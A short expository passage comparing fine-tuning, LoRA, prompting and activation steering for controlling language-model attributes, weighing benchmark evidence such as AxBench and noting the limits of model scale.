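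Fine-tuning suits a fixed task that will run many times and has at least a few hundred good examples. It has measured advantages for exact degrees of sentiment, less common languages, and styles where prompted models tend to change too little. The 2019 comparison in which PPLM beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 is weak evidence against fine-tuning because it included only one fine-tuned model. LoRA saves storage by keeping each attribute in a small separate file, although it scored below full fine-tuning at one of the two AxBench layers where both were tested.

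*From Weights to Activations* recommends weight changes for lasting and general behaviour, prompts for quick experiments, and steering for temporary or conditional changes. This advice is sensible, but it is based on how the methods work, not on tests of which one produces better text. The tests mostly use models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. On AxBench, prompting improved far more with the larger Gemma than the difference of means did, so prompting's lead over simple vectors may be wider on current models. PSR and RePS also improved with model size, so it is unclear how well-trained steering would compare with prompting on those models.
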